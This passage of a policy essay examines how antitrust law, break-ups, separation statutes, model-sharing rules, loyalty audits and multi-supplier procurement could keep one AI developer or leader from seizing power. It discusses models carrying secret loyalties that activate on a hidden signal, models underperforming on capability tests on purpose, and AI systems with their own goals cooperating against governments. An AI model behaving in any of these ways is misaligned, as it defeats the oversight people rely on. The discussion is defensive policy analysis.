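A court might still order the leader to share its model, but the U.S. Supreme Court made such orders rare in 2004, in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP*. A statute required Verizon to let rival telephone companies use its local network. When Verizon handled the rivals' orders badly, regulators fined it, and a law firm that was a customer of one rival sued under the Sherman Act. The Court rejected the suit. It reasoned that companies would invest less if they had to share whatever gave them an advantage, and that judges policing the sharing would make mistakes that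 could "chill the very conduct the antitrust laws are designed to protect".

Trinko leaves some room for holding a company liable when it refuses to deal with a rival. The Court gave weight to the regulators who were already supervising Verizon, and no regulator supervises AI developers' internal models in that way. The Court also kept an older precedent against a ski company that had ended a profitable joint ticket with its smaller neighbor, so a developer that suddenly cut off a rival it had long supplied might be liable. The essential facilities doctrine once went further and required even a lawful monopolist to deal with competitors who needed a facility they could not duplicate, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Distinction Between Monopoly and Monopolization in Antitrust Law* notes that Trinko put the doctrine in doubt. None of this would help much against a developer that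 had never sold its best model to anyone.

Competition law can block some ways a leader might extend its lead. A dominant developer would probably break the law if it signed exclusive contracts with every chip maker, and regulators can challenge a merger between developers before it happens. The law also bans share purchases that may substantially lessen competition, and in 1957 the Supreme Court applied that ban to a supplier's stake in its customer. Du Pont sold paint and fabric to General Motors and owned 23 percent of General Motors' stock, about the same share that Microsoft has in OpenAI. The Court found the holding illegal, and in 1961 it called for complete divestiture, twelve years after the government had sued. Courts could therefore undo some ties between clouds and developers without a separation statute, if they found that those ties harmed competition.

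Berin, Suzor and Cerione's *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence?* describes a class action filed in October 2025 over Microsoft's exclusive cloud deal with OpenAI. The plaintiffs alleged that the deal had harmed customers by restricting the supply of computing power, raising the price of ChatGPT subscriptions and lowering their quality. A win on every point would benefit subscribers but would not change the access OpenAI's staff have to its newest models.

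### What it takes to break up a company

The trial judge in the Microsoft case of the 1990s ordered something close to a separated stack, with Microsoft split into one company for the Windows operating system and another for applications. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed that Microsoft had broken the law but threw out the split, because the judge had ordered it without a hearing on remedies or an adequate explanation.

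The appeals court also set a higher standard for break-ups than for finding a violation. A company violates the law if its conduct "reasonably appears capable" of helping to keep its monopoly, but a break-up requires "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the conduct and the power. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), Judge Amit Mehta explains that the government need not prove the company would otherwise have lost its position, since nobody can reconstruct how a technology market would have developed. But the government does need more than an inference of a causal connection.

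Judge Mehta had found in 2024 that Google protected its search monopoly illegally, by paying Apple, phone makers and others to make it the default search engine. The government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, through which about 20 percent of American searches pass, and possibly the Android operating system later. He refused in September 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) lists four grounds for keeping Chrome with Google:

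- The government had not shown that milder remedies would fail.
- Google's dominance owed a good deal to lawful things, such as the quality of its search engine.
- Google's illegal contracts had not closed off Chrome, and most of its users lived outside the United States.
- A sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky", because Chrome depends on Google's systems and engineers.

The government's own economist expected a sale to move only about 7 percent of the market to Google's rivals. A judge asked to separate Google DeepMind from Google's cloud would face most of the same difficulties. DeepMind uses chips that Google designs, and much of its progress comes from good research.

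### How the Google decisions dealt with AI

AI strongly influenced the remedies Judge Mehta did order. No witness at the 2023 trial called generative AI a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing focused on it. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots. The judge concluded that the decree should also keep Google from extending its dominance in search to AI. He barred exclusive distribution contracts for the Gemini app as well as for search. He rewrote the definition of a competitor so that AI developers can apply for some of Google's search data and buy its search results.

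This remedy could add to a capability lead instead of reducing it, because two of the developers that could apply for Google's data, OpenAI and Anthropic, have led in AI more often than Google has. The effect would probably be small, since search data has little to do with the abilities that make a lead dangerous. Google makes a commercial version of this objection in its appeal. According to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026), it wants AI companies excluded because they are "already succeeding as wildly as any technology in human history".

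The judge also refused to make Google report its investments or to ban it from favoring its own products, two measures that an advocate of separating the stack might have wanted.

The remedies could still change. They took effect on February 3, 2026, but in late May Google still did not have to share any data, because nobody had settled the license terms or the privacy safeguards. In November the committee of experts overseeing the process told the judge that AI companies could receive Google's search results under a restriction that prevented "grounding", the use of search results to base a model's answers on facts, as Koenig (2026) reports in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*. The government has asked the D.C. Circuit to consider banning the default payments. Academics and rivals supporting the government say the "relatively modest remedies" leave Google able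 to dominate both search and AI, according to Koenig's *Search Rival, Advocates Back DOJ Against Google In DC Circ* (2026). The court will hear the appeals in January, Perlman (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, and it could overturn the whole ruling or toughen it.

A second Google case came closer to a dispute about a stack. Google owns both the software websites use to offer advertising space and AdX, an exchange where buyers bid for that space. Judge Leonie Brinkema found in April 2025 that Google had illegally tied the two together. The government asked her to order a sale of AdX, arguing that Google could not be trusted to run it fairly. She refused in September 2026, writing that "Lack of trust alone or desire for 'guaranteed certainty' cannot justify divestiture" (quoted in the National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral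 Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*).

Her conduct rules may still bring prices down. The government's expert estimated that ending one of Google's pricing rules would cut the exchange's fee from 20 percent to about 16.6 percent, according to the National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*. But Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech Business*, argues that the two rulings together change very little for Google's monopolies.

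If a court or Congress separated the AI stack, finding buyers would be difficult, as it was in that case. Nobody had identified a credible buyer for AdX, and a sale to Microsoft, an obvious candidate, would have triggered its own antitrust review. Few companies could afford Amazon's cloud business. Amazon could instead give its shareholders stock in a new, independent cloud company, but that works less well for a laboratory that earns little and depends on its parent's computers.

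### Dominance under European law

Dominance is also legal in the European Union unless a company abuses it, but European regulators treat more conduct as abuse than American courts do. They can act when a dominant company refuses to supply a rival, or charges so much for an input that the rival cannot make a profit. American courts usually dismiss such claims. The European Commission found that Google had abused its position by placing its own shopping links above those of comparison sites, while the FTC voted unanimously to drop its inquiry into the same practice.

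The EU's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, also regulates the largest platforms in advance. A company becomes a "gatekeeper" if, among other things, it earns at least €7.5 billion a year in the EU and has 45 million end users and 10,000 business users there. It must then let competitors' services work with its own and may not favor its own products in rankings. Regulators don't have to prove that the company has harmed anyone, which makes the act closer to a separation statute than to an antitrust suit.

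European law would therefore be more useful to a startup whose cloud provider treated it badly. It would be no better against a secret model, because a developer can't be dominant in a market where it sells nothing, and the gatekeeper test counts revenue and users.

### Years in court and weeks in the lead

European proceedings aren't quick either. The AdSense case in the table concerns contracts that stopped websites from showing rivals' search advertisements. On November 12, 2026, an adviser to the EU's highest court recommended reopening it, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*.

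| Case | Start | Remedy | Time between them | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search (US) | Complaint, October 2020 | Decision, September 2025 | 4 years and 10 months | Appeal hearing in January |
| Google advertising technology (US) | Complaint, January 2023 | Decision, September 2026 | 3 years and 7 months | Final judgment still in preparation |
| Google AdSense (EU) | Conduct from 2006 to 2016 | Fine of €1.49 billion, 2019 | 13 years from the first conduct | Annulled in 2024, may reopen |

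The search case took 1,778 days from complaint to remedies decision, and the government filed it two years before ChatGPT was released. Leading AI models have stayed in front for a median of seven weeks, so 36 leads of that length would fit within the case, as would five as long as GPT-4's 352-day lead. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged in the Microsoft case that litigation is slow relative to the industry, observing that "six years seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

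Slow courts also make break-ups less likely. Digiday's *Why Google's ad business escaped a breakup* reports that Judge Brinkema doubted anyone could predict the advertising market three to five years ahead, and that a sale would almost certainly have waited for years while Google appealed. Conduct rules could start within a year. If they fail, the government can ask the court for stronger measures, but that takes still longer. In 1968 the Supreme Court told a lower court to consider stronger measures against United Shoe Machinery because competition had not returned ten years after the first judgment.

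A pending case can change what a company does before the final order. A few weeks before the remedies hearing, for example, Google waived contract terms that had kept three Android partners from promoting rival AI assistants. A court can also issue a temporary order while a case continues. But both depend on a plausible violation, so neither affects a lead that a developer built lawfully.

### A separation statute written with power in mind

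Congress can bar a whole class of companies from owning certain businesses without proving that any of them broke the law, as it did with railroads in 1906. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Ending Platform Monopolies Act would have spared courts and regulators from examining practices one by one, but with a higher risk of forbidding harmless or useful ones. Legislation is also slow, but Congress could pass a separation rule before anyone had a dangerous lead.

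A statute meant to prevent a seizure of power would differ from current proposals in three ways.

The Ending Platform Monopolies Act applied to platforms with at least 50 million monthly American users or 100,000 business users, whose owners had a value or annual sales above $600 billion. A small laboratory with an exceptionally capable model but no customers would not be covered. A rule triggered by capability could use the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but becomes a weaker indicator each year as training becomes more efficient. It could instead use tests of what a model can do, though a model might perform badly on purpose.

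The statute should also use a fixed level of capability as its threshold instead of a lead over the next developer, because a law that covered only the leader would apply to a different company every few weeks. Capability is a poor trigger for divestiture, since no company can sell a division in seven weeks. It would work better as a trigger for duties that take effect at once, such as admitting inspectors or sharing access to a model, which a company can do in a day.

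**Internal deployment.** A developer that owned no chips or cloud could keep its best model to itself and still comply with every current proposal for separating the layers. The railroad law of 1906 banned railroads from hauling their own goods. By analogy, a developer could be allowed to sell access to its most capable models but not to use them in its own ventures. A narrow version might forbid a developer to design weapons or run hacking operations with them. A broad version would also forbid using them for AI research, which would weaken the feedback that turns a short lead into a large one. The broad version would be very hard to enforce, since developers already use their models for everyday programming, and it would also delay safety research. Amodei has proposed a milder restriction, a pause before a new model helps to build the next one.

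**Government use.** Antitrust law does not bind the federal government. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that nobody could sue the Postal Service under the Sherman Act, because it is part of the government. A statute meant to limit power would have to restrict agencies as well as companies, for instance by forbidding any agency from being a model's only user. It would be hard to enforce against a president who wanted exclusive access, because the president would control the Justice Department. Congress could let states and private citizens sue, and could give its own committees the same access to models that agencies have.

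With these changes, the statute would be mostly about who may use the best models and who can check how they are used. Several people who worry about AI-enabled coups have proposed measures that address these questions directly, without changing ownership.

### Selling every model that the developer uses

Cotra would require AI companies to let anyone buy any model they use internally. Outsiders, including the government and the developer's rivals, would then have the same AI as insiders. In the example where progress is eight times today's pace, even a rule with a two-week exemption for safety testing would cut the insiders' lead over customers from 24 months of progress at today's pace to four. Congress would have to create this duty, because in Trinko the Supreme Court declined to find such a duty in the Sherman Act.

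The obvious drawback is that dangerous abilities would spread. If a developer's staff use a model that can break into well-defended networks, criminals could buy the same ability. The developer could sell a filtered version, as Anthropic does with Fable, but its staff could then keep using the unfiltered one, and the rule would achieve little.

A defender of Cotra's rule could answer in two ways. The law could apply the same filters to the developer's staff, apart from a few small teams whose work outsiders can inspect. Or it could require the developer to sell the unfiltered version to vetted buyers only, as Anthropic does with Mythos, and put someone other than the developer in control of the buyer list. The second is more realistic, since somebody has to be able to study dangerous abilities, but it gives up the promise that anyone can buy.

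Price and quantity are easier to overlook. A company could comply while charging a million dollars for each question. It could also sell at a fair price but reserve 90 percent of its computing power for itself, so its staff ran nine copies of the model for every copy that outsiders ran. When the danger comes from billions of AI workers, access to an equally good model is little protection if outsiders can run far fewer copies. The rule would need a price cap, a guaranteed share of capacity for outsiders, and a regulator to supervise both.

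### Sharing with several stakeholders

Forethought recommends that developers share their most capable systems with multiple stakeholders, which could include Congress, the courts, several agencies, safety institutes and rival developers. Plotters would then no longer have exclusive access, and their opponents could use the same AI to find the plot, patch the computers it targeted and plan a response. Far fewer people would get dangerous abilities than under an open-sale rule.

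More holders still means more chances of theft or misuse. If every stakeholder keeps its own copy of the weights, a foreign spy only has to break into the least secure one. The developer could reduce that risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting the others send requests, but then it could cut off their access during a coup. The export controls of June show how quickly customers can lose access. One compromise is to deposit a sealed copy with a body that neither the president nor the company controls, for use only if normal access fails. The choice between copies and remote access seems the hardest part of this proposal, and it depends on whether the designers think theft and misuse are more likely than a loss of access.

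Who picks the stakeholders also matters. If they all belong to the executive branch, the measure does nothing about a coup led by the president.

### Audits for secret loyalties

Forethought also wants AI models audited for secret loyalties. Outside auditors could examine the training data, test the model in simulated crises and check who had instructed the systems that built it. Since a whole AI workforce might descend from a few compromised models, finding the loyalty in one of them could expose it throughout the workforce.

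Testing alone will probably not be enough. If each test had a 50 percent chance of revealing a hidden loyalty, ten independent tests would all miss it less than once in a thousand times. But if the loyalty appears only after a particular signal that the auditors never think of, all ten tests will miss it. Audits may also finish too late. METR's examination of Anthropic took 11 weeks. If research moved eight times as fast as it does now, a model would be about 20 months of progress, at today's pace, behind the latest work by the end of such an audit.

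Auditors can partly answer this objection by monitoring the training process as well as the model. They could keep tamper-proof records of every training run and require several people to approve each change, which would make a secret loyalty hard to insert, whatever signal it uses. Permanent evaluators inside the company, which Amodei has promised, could do this continuously. The work has to begin while human researchers are still in charge, because colleagues are most likely to notice something odd. Audits do little to spread dangerous abilities, although an auditor who learns a developer's methods could leak or sell them.

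### Buying from several independent suppliers

Governments could also buy the AI for their critical systems from several independent providers, as Forethought advises. Suppose each supplier has an independent 2 percent chance of delivering secretly disloyal robots. An army that bought all its robots from one supplier would face a 2 percent chance that all of them were disloyal. If three suppliers each provided a third, the chance that some were disloyal would rise to nearly 6 percent, but the chance that most were disloyal would fall to about 0.1 percent.

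A disloyal third could still be enough if the rest of the army stood by, so the loyal robots would need instructions to resist. The suppliers may also not be independent. Their models might run in the same cloud, or one company might have trained its model on another's output. Cotra raises the more disturbing possibility that AI systems trained in similar ways might all develop goals of their own, and that those running rival armies might then cooperate against both governments.

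A government can reduce the weaknesses its AI systems share by insisting on different clouds, weights and training methods. Competition policy can contribute most to this measure, because a government can't buy from three good suppliers unless three exist. Separation helps if it leads more companies to enter the model layer, but hurts if it weakens the followers that would have become the second and third suppliers. If one developer is far ahead, buying from the others also means defending the country partly with worse AI, which an army will resist when it fears a foreign enemy more than a coup.

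### AI that obeys the law

Cotra's other proposal would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and to adopt internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive to secretly train them otherwise. Human soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, and lawful AI would restore some of that protection after robots replace soldiers. The proposal would work even against a company with a long lead and exclusive access, because the plotters' own models would refuse to help them.

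A coup often begins with an argument about what the law says, which is a problem for law-abiding AI. A president might declare an emergency and produce a legal opinion to support it. If the AI has to judge whether he is right, the company that trained it has in effect taken over part of the courts' work. A leader who wins power through elections and legal maneuvers could also change the law first, and the AI would then obey him. In a dictatorship, law-abiding AI would enforce the dictator's laws.

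Supporters could reply that the training only needs to settle clear cases, such as orders to arrest judges or cancel an election. In disputed cases, the AI would stop and ask for confirmation from more than one authority, perhaps a court and the president. That would keep the leader from taking over quickly, though not from doing so slowly through legal means. Users have found ways around models' safeguards before, so this measure also depends on security and audits. The training does not spread dangerous abilities, and it would make selling powerful models somewhat safer, because customers' copies would also refuse criminal requests.

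Cotra says both of her rules need a third party to check compliance. The other measures need one too, and the cost of the checks would fall hardest on small developers unless the rules applied only above a high level of capability. The table compares the measures with separation and with court-ordered conduct rules.

| Measure | Effect on market power | Effect on a decisive lead | Main weakness |
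|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct rules after an antitrust case | Can lower prices and open up distribution | Almost none | Takes years and requires a violation |
| Separating chips, cloud and models | Removes the profit from foreclosure | Stops an integrated company from suddenly taking rivals' computing power, but leaves the leader's model intact | May weaken the closest followers |
| Selling every model used internally | Gives customers and rivals the best model sooner | Narrows the gap between insiders and outsiders | Spreads dangerous abilities |
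| Sharing with several stakeholders | Little, unless rivals are included | Gives a plot's opponents comparable AI | Remote access can be cut, and copies can be stolen |
| Audits for secret loyalties | None, or a small burden on newcomers | Makes a hidden loyalty harder to insert | Tests may miss the signal |
| Several independent suppliers | Supports demand for more than one developer | Keeps one supplier from controlling the state's defenses | Suppliers may share a flaw |
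| AI trained to obey the law | None | Makes the plotters' own AI refuse to help | Fails if the plotters change the law first |
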